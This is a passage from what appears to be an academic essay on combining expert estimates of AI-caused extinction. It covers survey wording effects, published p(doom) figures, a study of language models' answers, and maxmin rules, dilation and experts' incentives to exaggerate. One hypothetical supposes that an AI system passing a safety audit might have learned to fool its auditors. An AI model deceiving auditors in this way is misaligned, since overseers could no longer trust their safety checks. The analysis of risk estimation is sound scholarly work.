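Estimates are much higher for less severe outcomes. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median for more than 10% of people dying by the same date was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT study of 272 experts, calls outcomes "catastrophic" if they could include a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its experts' estimates of more than 10% by 2030 are for these outcomes, so they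 do not belong in a hull for extinction.

### Wording, dates and conditions

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts assigned three versions of the extinction question at random, which makes the survey a good test of how much wording matters. All three versions mention disempowerment as well as extinction.

| What causes the outcome, and by when | Respondents | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
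| Future AI advances, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the second version should have received lower answers than the first, but it received higher ones. The difference in means is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. The group's answers are therefore inconsistent, although no individual contradicted herself, since each saw only one version. Naming a particular cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

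Adding a 100-year limit to the question lowered the mean estimate by less than two percentage points and left the range of the middle half of estimates about as wide as before. The lack of a time limit therefore probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement among researchers.

A fourth question had a larger effect on the mean. It asked respondents to assume that AI would one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Having to leave room for the other four outcomes may have discouraged very high answers.

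Dates mattered more in the tournament, where they were much nearer to the present. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The AI experts' medians for the same years were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. For earlier dates, most answers were closer to zero, but the ratios between them were larger. Some AI experts' answers for 2030 were about ten billion times higher than others'. A decision based on expected loss depends on the gap in percentage points, so even an enormous ratio between two tiny probabilities may not affect it.

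Experts can also give different probabilities because they disagree about which earlier events are likely. The institute's panel gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert's probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. Suppose two experts both accept these figures and consider no other scenario, but one thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and the other thinks it is 80% likely. Their overall probabilities are 3.6% and 8.4%. If a survey collected only these overall figures, the experts would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they disagree only about how fast it will progress.

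### Figures from well-known people

News articles often quote a person's "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists twelve such estimates. The lowest is 0%, from the investor Marc Andreessen, and the highest is 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Without those two, the list still runs from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). Grey and Segerie warn that many of these people give no time frame and that they mean different things by doom.

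The original statements confirm the second warning. Grey and Segerie's list and Shendruk's both give 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as estimating the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The 20% listed for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was for an outcome that "turns out catastrophic". Neither statement is specifically about extinction. LeCun seems to have declined to give a number, saying only that extinction from AI was less likely than extinction from an asteroid.

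Shendruk's list gives the estimate of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as "above 0%". Read literally as a set of probabilities, this entry excludes only zero, so it alone makes the hull nearly vacuous. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is also a set, but it lies well inside the interval that the other entries produce, so it doesn't change that interval.

The lists also give different figures for the same person. Grey and Segerie put Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 10% to 20%. In the same month, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) put him at 50%. The discrepancy would change an average of the list but not its hull, because neither figure is near either end of the range. The hull does depend on whether the compilers recorded the most extreme estimates correctly.

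*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects new figures that several AI researchers gave in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no timeframe in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

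These three numbers can't go into one hull as they stand. If Hubinger's figure were exactly 10% and the risk stayed the same in every later decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 54%, higher than Irving's figure. But Hubinger may well expect most of the danger to come in the next few years, and then his figure for 2100 would be much lower. Williams's 70% is conditional on there being no regulation or slowdown. If he thinks that condition has a 50% chance of holding, his overall probability is at least 35%, and how much higher it is depends on how dangerous he thinks AI would be with regulation or a slowdown.

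People easily lose the dates when they repeat such figures. Shendruk quotes Hubinger on the next decade, but later in the same article describes the claim as a 10% chance of destruction by 2030.

### One question and one group

Differences in wording do not seem to be the main reason these intervals are so wide, because the range was still wide in the tournament, where everyone forecast the same event by the same date. The tournament also gave participants background material and put them into teams with money at stake for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The hull of their forecasts ran from 0% to 92%, and even with the zeros left out, the 95th percentile was nearly 400,000 times the 5th.

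For comparison, changing the event from mass death to extinction lowered the groups' medians by at most a factor of six, and moving the date from 2050 to 2100 raised them by at most a factor of thirteen. Differences in the event or date can explain why one survey's median is 1% and another's is 5%, but not why people in the tournament gave answers of one in a million and one in three to the same question, so most of the disagreement within the tournament must be real.

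Fixing the group as well narrows the bounds only a little. Shendruk reports that answers ran from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group in the tournament. Among the 29 AI experts, two gave far lower figures than the rest, whose answers were spread fairly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty. The 15 general experts on existential risk agreed most closely, but their answers still differed by a factor of ten or more. They were also one of the smallest groups, which may explain part of their agreement, because the highest of 15 randomly chosen answers is only a rough estimate of a field's 94th percentile.

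A group may agree more closely only because it leaves out people who think differently. No respondent at the 2026 summit gave less than 5%, which was the median answer among AI researchers in 2023, so a panel of similar people would exclude the views of close to half the researchers. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts because they disagreed about the risk, which guaranteed a wide set. The concerned participants, all of them experts, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20%.

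The choice of group can also change the typical answer a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event that adapted the question from the researchers' survey. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% and its median was in the 40% to 60% range, while the researchers' mean was 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, and people picked from ranges instead of writing a number. More than two years of AI progress had also passed. Any of these could explain part of the gap.

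In a follow-up to the tournament, researchers checked the short-range forecasts and found no meaningful relationship between the experts' accuracy and their long-range estimates of risk. The experts' forecasting records so far therefore give no reason to narrow the interval from either end.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty, which a single number leaves out, accounted for the rest. This split is for all the panel's questions together and could be different for extinction.

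Dropping the most extreme answers produces intervals that look more useful, but the choice of source then matters a great deal. The middle 90% of answers ends at 70% for the AI researchers and at about 37% for the tournament (excluding zeros). The safeguard that costs 20% of the loss from a catastrophe is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 40%. A maxmin decision-maker would buy it if she used the researchers' range and decline it if she used the tournament's. She could not choose between the ranges by their accuracy, because the researchers and the tournament participants answered questions about different events.

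### Why the agreement among language models is weak evidence

One recent source does give a narrow range. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the researchers' question, word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers' 23.

A little of this narrowness arises because Kauk averaged each model's answers over five runs, which removes much of the random variation, while each researcher answered only once. The study's reliability figures suggest that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still far below the figure for people.

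The larger problem is that the models' answers are not independent. Language models learn from much of the same human-written text, which probably includes published surveys of AI researchers, perhaps with this very question and its results. The models referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Developers also train models to answer sensitive questions in particular ways, and many of the 241 models are versions of one another, since there were on average seven per developer. Nobody knows how strongly the models' errors are correlated, but if the correlation were 0.8, all 241 would be equivalent to about 1.25 independent models under the formula used earlier for economic forecasters.

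Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points for those released from then on. Better models may be converging on a well-founded estimate, or developers may be using more of the same data and similar training methods. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates, though it raised the upper limits of their ranges. If reasoning had produced the 10% figure, more reasoning might have changed it.

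More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, a pattern that simple copying does not obviously explain. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheapest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk treats this only as an association, since price is an imperfect measure of capability. Developers could test whether models copy published estimates by training one without them and seeing whether it still gave an estimate of about 10%.

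The hull of the researchers' probabilities is already vacuous, so adding the models to the panel would not change it. Replacing the researchers with the models would make the hull much narrower, but only by hiding a disagreement that still exists among the people whose writing the models learned from.

### The ranges compared

The table leaves out surveys of the general public. Some entries in the last column give the middle half of the answers and others give the middle 90%, which is a wider range for the same answers, so the entries are not all directly comparable.

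| Panel and date | Event | Number of answers | Full range | Middle range or median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 1,321 | 0% to 100% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
| Tournament participants, June to October 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 163 | 0% to 92% | Middle 90%, without zeros: 0.0001% to 37% |
| AI safety researchers, 2021 | Existential risk from AI, two versions | 44 | About 1% to 99% | Medians: 20% and 30% |
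| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 59 | 5% to 95% | Middle half: 14% to 50% |
| Expert panel, May to June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Medians: 2% after slow progress, 10% after rapid |
| Well-known people, list of September 2025 | Varies | 12 | 0% to 99.9% | Not comparable |
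| Language models, November 2026 | Same question as the AI researchers | 241 | Not reported | Middle 90%: 3.5% to 15.8% |

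## What can be decided and learned from a near-vacuous interval

A decision-maker can apply maxmin to a vacuous interval, but the experts' answers then have no influence on her choice. Suppose an act has utility a if a catastrophe is coming and b if it is not. Its expected utility is b at one end of the interval and a at the other, and its worst case is the lower of the two:

V(f) = min(a, b).

The formula contains only payoffs, not probabilities. Doing nothing scores −1. A safeguard that halves the probability of catastrophe and costs 20% of the loss scores −0.7, because if the catastrophe is otherwise certain, she pays 0.2 and still has a 50% chance of losing 1. She therefore buys the safeguard, and would do so at any price below 50% of the loss. Adding a thousand experts who all said 1% would not change this limit. With the panel of five, whose hull has an upper end of 90%, the limit falls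 only to 45%.

Alpha-maxmin uses both ends of the interval, but when the interval is vacuous, her attitude to ambiguity, α, replaces the evidence. Doing nothing scores −α and buying scores −0.2 − α/2, which are the earlier formulas with α in place of p. She buys if α is above 0.4, just as someone with a single probability buys if p is above 0.4.

### Total outcomes or the difference made

So far, utility has measured how well things turn out overall. A decision-maker might instead value the difference her own act makes compared with doing nothing. For a safeguard that halves p at a cost of c, that difference is

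p/2 − c.

The difference the safeguard makes is smallest when p is lowest. With the panel of five and a cost of 20%, it runs from −0.1995 at the lowest report to +0.25 at the highest. Doing nothing always makes a difference of zero, so maxmin applied to these differences rejects the safeguard. On the vacuous interval, it rejects every safeguard that has a cost and no other benefit, because that interval includes the possibility that there was no danger.

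With a single probability, the two ways of counting rank acts the same, because measuring relative to doing nothing subtracts the same number from every act's expected value. With a set of priors, that number depends on the prior, so the subtraction can move the worst case from one end of the interval to the other and change the ranking. The table shows, for the vacuous interval, the price below which a safeguard that halves the risk is worth buying under each rule, as a share of the loss.

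| Rule | Total outcomes | Difference made |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 50% | 0% |
| Alpha-maxmin with α = 0.75 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Minimax regret | 25% | 25% |

Minimax regret gives the same limit in both columns because it compares acts at each probability separately, so the subtracted number cancels out. Maximality is unaffected for the same reason, but it does not settle the choice at any price between 0% and 50%.

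In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) apply this distinction to philanthropy. Some donors prefer proven health programmes to work on extinction risk because the programmes' effects are less ambiguous. Greaves and colleagues reply that this reasoning requires donors to be averse to ambiguity in the difference they themselves make. The risk of extinction is already very ambiguous, and they see no particular reason to think that efforts to reduce it make the total value of the world more ambiguous. The halving safeguard makes that value less ambiguous. With the panel of five, the expected utility of doing nothing varies by 0.899 across the interval, and the expected utility of buying the safeguard varies by half as much.

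They also show that donors who each care about the difference they make themselves can do worse as a group. Bussaba and Rochana each choose one of Ellsberg's two urns, and someone then draws one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. In the known urn, half the balls are black and half are red, and a win saves 10 lives. In the unknown urn, the chance of black is between 40% and 60%, and a win saves, say, 10.5 lives. If each woman judges the urns by their worst case, she expects to save 5 lives with the known urn and only 4.2 with the unknown one, so both choose the known urn. Exactly one of them then wins, and they save 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, they would have been certain to save 10.5.

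Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences are not purely benevolent, but they do not call them wrong. *Better difference-making views* raises the related objection that aversion to risk in the difference one makes privileges a default option and may lead to general inaction. It extends some of its objections to cover ambiguity. The vacuous interval is an extreme case, because maxmin then forbids any act that might turn out worse than the default.

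A government is responsible for what happens to its citizens, so it has good reason to count total outcomes. But under maxmin it would then spend up to half the value of everything at stake on a safeguard that halves the probability of catastrophe, however weak the evidence of danger. Maxmin is not a sensible guide under either way of counting when the interval excludes no probabilities.

### Buchak and Mogensen on giving

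Buchak also finds that ambiguity aversion can favour proven programmes, but she places the ambiguity in how much an intervention lowers the risk. In her example, a disaster with a utility of −100 has a small probability. A steady programme is known to add 1 to expected utility. "Existential insurance" lowers the probability of the disaster by about one percentage point, so it also adds about 1. If the reduction could be anywhere from zero to two points, the insurance adds between 0 and 2. A donor with α at 0.75 values that at 0.5 and prefers the steady programme.

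The ambiguity here is about how well the insurance works, and it adds to the ambiguity already in the world. The halving safeguard, by contrast, reduces overall ambiguity because it cuts an ambiguous danger by a known proportion. Buchak allows for such cases, noting that an ambiguity-averse donor may favour a gift that hedges against existing ambiguity.

Buchak distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Risk avoidance favours the insurance over the steady programme, so a donor who is averse to both risk and ambiguity could choose either, depending on which attitude is stronger. Buchak doesn't settle which attitudes donors should have. She also leaves open whether each donor should take other people's gifts as given or donors should consider the combined effect of all their gifts.

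Mogensen's argument in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) does not rely on ambiguity aversion. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. Saving a child's life is better than granting a wish, all else equal, but he argues that effects over centuries and millennia account for nearly all the difference in expected value. Saving children might raise or lower the future population, and either could be good or bad. It might also make human extinction very slightly more or less likely, and even that small change could outweigh every nearer-term effect.

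Mogensen therefore thinks that a reasonable person's set of priors will include at least one under which Make-A-Wish does more good than the malaria charity. Under maximality, she then need not prefer the malaria charity. He expects similar trouble for efforts to reduce extinction risk, since there is little good evidence that they work. He admits he cannot prove that anyone's set must be so wide. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but does not know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

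Maximality has its own difficulty with wide intervals, which Mogensen illustrates with a pair of bets from the philosopher Adam Elga. One wins $15 if an event does not happen and loses $10 if it does, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the event's probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 90%, each bet has a positive expected value under some priors and a negative one under others. Maximality therefore permits an agent to decline each bet in turn and forgo the guaranteed $5.

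Mogensen notes that she avoids this if she follows maxmin and plans ahead, but he thinks it absurd to require everyone to act as if the worst estimate were correct.

### What shared evidence does to the interval

If the interval is too wide to decide with, the natural response is to look for evidence. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = L × old odds,

where L is how many times likelier the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. When all the experts agree on L, every prior in the hull has its odds multiplied by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the whole interval slides along the log-odds scale without getting any narrower. With the panel of five, the odds at the upper end are 8,991 times those at the lower end, and they stay so whatever the panel learns.

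The width in percentage points does change. The last column of the table concerns the safeguard that costs 20%, which is worth buying when p is above 40%.

| Evidence | Lower end | Upper end | Safeguard costing 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 90% | Experts divided |
| 10 times likelier if catastrophe is coming | 0.99% | 98.9% | Experts divided |
| 666 times likelier if catastrophe is coming | 40% | 99.98% | On the point of unanimous support |
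| 13.5 times likelier if it is not | 0.007% | 40% | On the point of unanimous rejection |
| 891 times likelier if it is not | 0.0001% | 1% | All reject it |

A warning that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming widens the interval from about 90 percentage points to 98. Lowering the upper end to 1% takes reassuring evidence with a factor of about 891. Ten independent findings, each twice as likely if no catastrophe is coming, would be enough, since together they give a factor of 1,024. Settling whether to buy the safeguard takes much less evidence, since a reassuring factor slightly above 13.5 is enough for all five experts to reject it.

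Updating never moves an endpoint at 0 or 1, so a vacuous interval stays vacuous after any evidence that is possible both with and without a catastrophe. Removing 0 and 1 does not help if every number between them remains. For any such number and any value of L, some prior in the set updates to that number, so the updated set still contains them all.

### Evidence that experts read differently

Experts may also disagree about L, as Ann and Ben did, and this can change the interval's width in log-odds. Suppose the expert at 90% thinks a warning sign is ten times as likely before a catastrophe as otherwise, and the expert at 0.1% thinks it is no evidence either way. If the sign appears, the interval widens to 0.1% to 98.9%.

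Disagreement about L can also widen an interval whatever the evidence is. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* calls this dilation, and defines it as a case where the interval for an event lies strictly inside its interval given each possible result of an experiment. Suppose Eve and Finn both put a catastrophe at 10% and give an AI system an even chance of passing a safety audit. Eve would find a pass reassuring, so she would move to 2% after a pass and 18% after a fail. Finn thinks a pass would mean that the system had learned to fool auditors, so he would move to 18% after a pass and 2% after a fail. Their hull is exactly 10% before the audit and runs from 2% to 18% afterwards, whatever the result.

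Now suppose a safeguard that halves the risk costs 7.5% of the loss, so it is worth buying if p is above 15%. Before the audit, a maxmin decision-maker who uses the hull would decline it. After either result, her worst-case p is 18%, so she would buy it. Evaluated before the audit, buying regardless of the result has an expected utility of −0.125, compared with −0.10 for declining. If she can't bind herself to ignore the result, she would pay up to 2.5% of the loss not to hear it. Mogensen counts this willingness to pay to avoid free information among the drawbacks of maxmin.

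Some critics think dilation refutes imprecise probabilities, because free information should not leave anyone predictably less certain. Pedersen and Wheeler reply that dilation cannot occur if the event and the experiment are stochastically independent under every prior in the set. Taking the convex hull of a panel's priors can break this independence, but it preserves irrelevance, so learning the result still leaves the interval unchanged. Dilation also cannot occur when the experts agree on L, because both ends of the interval then move in the same direction.

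For a panel, dilation reveals an existing disagreement. Eve and Finn agreed on 10% but not on what a pass would mean. The wider interval fairly describes their views after the audit. The odd behaviour comes from reapplying maxmin to the updated interval after each new piece of evidence.

### Agreement in the long run

Levi expected inquiry to strengthen the weak consensus that a hull represents. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, give conditions under which this happens. They start from a 1990 theorem by Schervish and Seidenfeld about the hull of finitely many probability functions that agree on which events have probability zero. If everyone updates by Bayes' rule on the same increasingly detailed evidence, every prior in the hull assigns probability 1 to the event that the largest difference between any two updated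 priors shrinks to zero.

Updating the hull gives the hull of the experts' updated probability functions, so no two priors in it can be further apart than the two experts who differ most. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that each pair of experts converges. This convergence is consistent with the fixed width in log-odds, because the same width covers fewer percentage points as all the probabilities approach 0 or 1 together.

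Stewart and Nielsen extend the result to Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Among other conditions, everyone must adopt the same new probabilities for the evidence, and nobody may expect those probabilities to drift in a particular direction. An interval from 10% to 90% can then shrink to a single probability, such as 80%, whereas ordinary updating on evidence that eventually settles the question leads to 0% or 100%.

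The panel of five can meet the conditions of the 1990 theorem because nobody on it answered 0% or 100%, but the 2023 survey of AI researchers includes both answers and so cannot. The theorems also put no limit on how long agreement takes, and they assume evidence that eventually settles every question. The only evidence that would settle the question of extinction in the pessimists' favor might be extinction itself, when nobody could use it.

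### Three responses

One response is to accept that surveys rule out almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the best support for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that nobody has good grounds for trusting one forecaster over another. Insurers can count past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts using the frequency of small ones and the physics of impacts. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no comparable past cases and no reliable theory.

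Track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never answers below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to tell from their scores with 95% confidence which was better. If we can't tell from someone's record that she turns one in a million into 1%, her record is no reason to drop either figure from the set. The drawback of keeping both is that the payoffs and the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity then determine the decision.

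Another response is to look for acts that do well across the interval. An act that beats another at both ends also beats it at every probability in between. If the lower end is 0.1%, a safeguard that halves the risk beats doing nothing across the interval if it costs less than 0.05% of the loss. If the lower end is zero, the safeguard must also have other benefits that exceed its cost, as better computer security might by preventing ordinary theft. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, which are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

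That is the difference-made test at the low end of the interval. A reader's reply to their essay asks whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A free measure that removed a twentieth of the danger would be worth adopting at any probability above zero, but if the probability were 90%, it would still leave a risk of 85.5%. Such measures are an easy first step, but they don't help decide whether to adopt expensive safeguards.

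The most radical response is to stop using these probabilities in policy, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue for. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a guess expressed as a number is not a reason. They would therefore reject restrictions on AI development, and they also think such restrictions would probably increase the risk. Their point about legitimacy is a strong objection to citing a survey average as if it were a measurement. But declining to restrict AI also has consequences, and placing the whole burden of proof on those who want restrictions has much the same effect as acting on the low end of the interval.

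In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes keeping the question about probability and also asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. A third of the faces she has seen have stars, so she might put the probability of a star at 1/3. But only one of the six faces is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief is 1/6. The three unseen faces might have stars too, so the Plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between the two figures measures her ignorance.

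The extra questions could reveal what experts disagree about. In one study, a group of sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Under Lohn's method, the probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence on both sides. Lohn shows that both groups could give the evidence for catastrophe the same weight, a Belief of 0.05%, and differ only over the evidence against it. The sceptics might assign 49.95% to the evidence against catastrophe and the concerned group 0.15%, with ignorance making up the rest.

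Combining experts' judgments is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, so their hull runs from 15% to 20%. If both assign their remaining certainty to there being no catastrophe, one standard combination rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the remainder is ignorance instead, both rules give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

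His questions would give a government better information, but the government would still need a rule for acting on the answers. An expert who assigned 0.1% to the evidence for catastrophe and 0.3% to the evidence against it would have a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, so even one expert's answers can produce a near-vacuous interval.

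## When an expert gains by reporting an extreme number

Any expert can widen a panel's interval by reporting a number outside it, but only an expert who gave the lowest or highest answer can narrow it. On the panel of four, whose hull runs from 0.1% to 20%, only the expert who said 20% can lower the upper end, and she can lower it only to 5%, the second-highest answer.

A rule is strategy-proof if no expert can get a result she prefers by misreporting her probability. The hull is strategy-proof if experts care only about the interval itself. *The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2025) studies rules for merging several people's intervals into one. One rule, like the hull, takes the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. Nobody gains by lying under this rule if each person has a favourite interval and never likes an interval better for having ends further from the favourite's. The same is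 true if the rule skips a fixed number of the most extreme ends on each side, but not if it averages the ends.

Protopapas (2018), in *On strategy-proofness and single-peakedness*, considers people who each have one favourite point and compare intervals by their best and worst points. An expert with such preferences also can't gain by reporting a false number when the reports are combined into their hull. If she reports honestly, the hull contains her own number, so its best point is already her favourite. Its worst point is one of its ends, and she can't move that end closer to her number by misreporting.

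Experts on a catastrophe probably care more about what the government does than about the interval it publishes, so whether they gain by lying depends on how the government turns the interval into a decision.

### Shared values and a graded choice

In the earlier example, a government could proceed with a new technology, halt it or hedge. Now let it choose any level of restriction x, from 0 for proceeding to 1 for halting. The result is worth 10(1 − x²) if the technology is safe and 10(1 − (1 − x)²) if it is dangerous. Proceeding and halting have the same payoffs as before, and a half restriction is worth 7.5 either way. To an expert who puts the probability of danger at q, and who values outcomes as the government does, level x has an expected utility of

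10 × [1 − q(1 − q) − (x − q)²].

She therefore wants x to equal q, and she likes other levels less the further they are from q.

When a menu is graded like this, a maxmin government picks the best act for the least favourable probability in its set. Call the least favourable probability over the whole range from 0 to 1 m. Here m is 50%, and the best available expected utility rises steadily in both directions from there. If the hull does not contain m, the least favourable probability is therefore the end of the hull nearest to it. In every case, the government acts on

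r = the median of the lowest report, m and the highest report.

The value of r is 20% for the panel of four and 50% for the panel of five. The fifth expert, who believes the probability is 90%, would have had the same effect by reporting any probability of 50% or more.

Honest reporting is a best reply under this rule, whatever the other experts report, because no expert can bring r closer to her own probability by misreporting it. Suppose her probability is above r and she reports it honestly. If r is m, somebody else has reported m or less, so raising her report changes nothing and lowering it can only reduce r or leave it unchanged. If r is the lowest report, somebody else made it, and she can change r only by reporting a still lower number, which reduces it. r cannot be the highest report, because hers is higher. The same argument in reverse covers an expert whose probability is below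 r.

The result does not depend on these particular payoffs. Suppose one act is best at probability r and another is best at a higher probability. The second act's advantage over the first changes linearly with the probability. That advantage is at most zero at r and at least zero at the higher probability, so it can't be positive anywhere below r. An expert who believes less than r therefore never prefers the act chosen for the higher probability to the one chosen for r.

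Economists call preferences of this kind single-peaked. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied voting rules that ask each person only for a favourite point. If such a rule is strategy-proof, treats everyone alike and never picks a result that everybody would swap for another, it takes the median of the n favourites and n − 1 fixed numbers, which later writers call phantom voters. Maxmin belongs to this family, with every phantom at m. For the panel of five, the government in effect takes the median of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% and four phantom votes for 50%.

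### When the only choices are to proceed or halt

Many policy choices are not graded. If the government can only proceed or halt, and cannot draw lots between them, proceeding has a worst case of 10 × (1 − highest report) and halting has a worst case of 10 × the lowest report. It therefore halts when

lowest report + highest report > 1.

One expert believes the probability of danger is 55%, and her colleague has reported 30%. She wants the government to halt because she thinks danger is more likely than not. If she honestly reports 55%, the two ends of the range sum to 0.85 and the government proceeds. If she reports 80%, they sum to 1.1 and it halts.

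The colleague, who wants the government to proceed, can respond by lowering his report to 10%, which brings the sum down to 0.9. She can then say 95%, he can say 0%, and the exchange ends only when she says 100%. The sum is then exactly 1, so the government's tie-breaking rule determines the decision. The experts were originally 25 points apart, but their reports now produce a vacuous interval from 0 to 1.

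With the graded menu, the same two beliefs gave r = 50%, and neither expert could have changed that by exaggerating. If the government could choose between its two acts at random, it would toss a fair coin, and exaggerating would again have no effect. The problem arises when 50% lies inside the hull and the government can't compromise. Maxmin then compares how far the two ends of the hull are from 50%, which rewards whoever reports the more extreme number.

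*Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) considers a similar problem, in which a town wants to put a building at a generalised median but only some sites are available. Its mechanism picks the nearest available site and breaks ties by a fixed rule. The equivalent here would be to proceed if both reports are below 50%, halt if both are above it, and otherwise follow a default chosen in advance. Neither expert could then gain by lying. But the government would no longer be using maxmin, and if the reports were 45% and 95%, a default of proceeding would look reckless to anyone who cares about the worst case.

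Not every choice between two acts has this problem. With the safeguard that costs 20% of the loss, only the highest report matters, and the government buys the safeguard if that report is above 40%. An expert who shares the government's values wants the purchase only if her own probability is above 40%, so her honest report is enough to secure it. An expert who opposes the purchase gains nothing by reporting a lower number, because that doesn't change anyone else's report.

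### When experts count the catastrophe differently

So far the experts have shared the government's values. Suppose now that a government can remove any share x of the danger, at a cost of x²/2 of the loss from a catastrophe. Its expected utility is

−p(1 − x) − x²/2,

which is highest when x equals p. Every act short of removing the whole danger gets worse as p rises, so m is 100% and a maxmin government acts on the highest report. With the panel of four, it removes 20% of the danger.

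The expert who believes the probability is 5% may consider a catastrophe ten times worse than the government does, perhaps because she counts future generations and the government doesn't. She then wants x to be 50%, ten times her probability, and she can get that by reporting 50%.

| Her report | Share of danger removed | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (honest) | 20% | −0.42 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.375 |
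| 100% | 100% | −0.5 |

She doesn't want to go further, because if she reported 100%, the government would spend more than even she thinks the danger justifies. That would leave her worse off than if she had told the truth.

The rule is still strategy-proof in Moulin's sense, since she does best by naming the policy she most wants. But the government asked for her belief, and it can't tell her apart from an expert who shares its values and believes 50%. If it knew that she multiplied by ten, it could divide her answer by ten, but this would recover only beliefs below 10%, because every such expert who believes 10% or more would answer 100%.

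When a safeguard has a fixed price, she has no reason to moderate her report. She expects the safeguard that halves the risk to save 25% of the government's loss and cost 20% of it, so she wants it. Any report above 40% will get it, so reporting 100% leaves her no worse off than reporting 41%. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), which studies advisers who are paid for their forecasts but also have a stake in the decision, similarly finds that the temptation to misreport is strongest at the boundaries between decisions.

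Understating is much less powerful than overstating, because a single expert can make the government buy the safeguard, but preventing a purchase may take false answers from several. An expert might put the probability at 60% but want the safeguard only if it were above 80%, because the safeguard's cost counts double for her. She can prevent the purchase by reporting 20%, but only if nobody else reports more than 40%.

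### Alpha-maxmin and the race to the ends

Alpha-maxmin gives experts a reason to exaggerate even when they share the government's values. In the graded safeguard problem, each act has its worst case at the highest report and its best case at the lowest. Since expected utility changes along a straight line between them, the government acts as if it believed

r = α × highest report + (1 − α) × lowest report.

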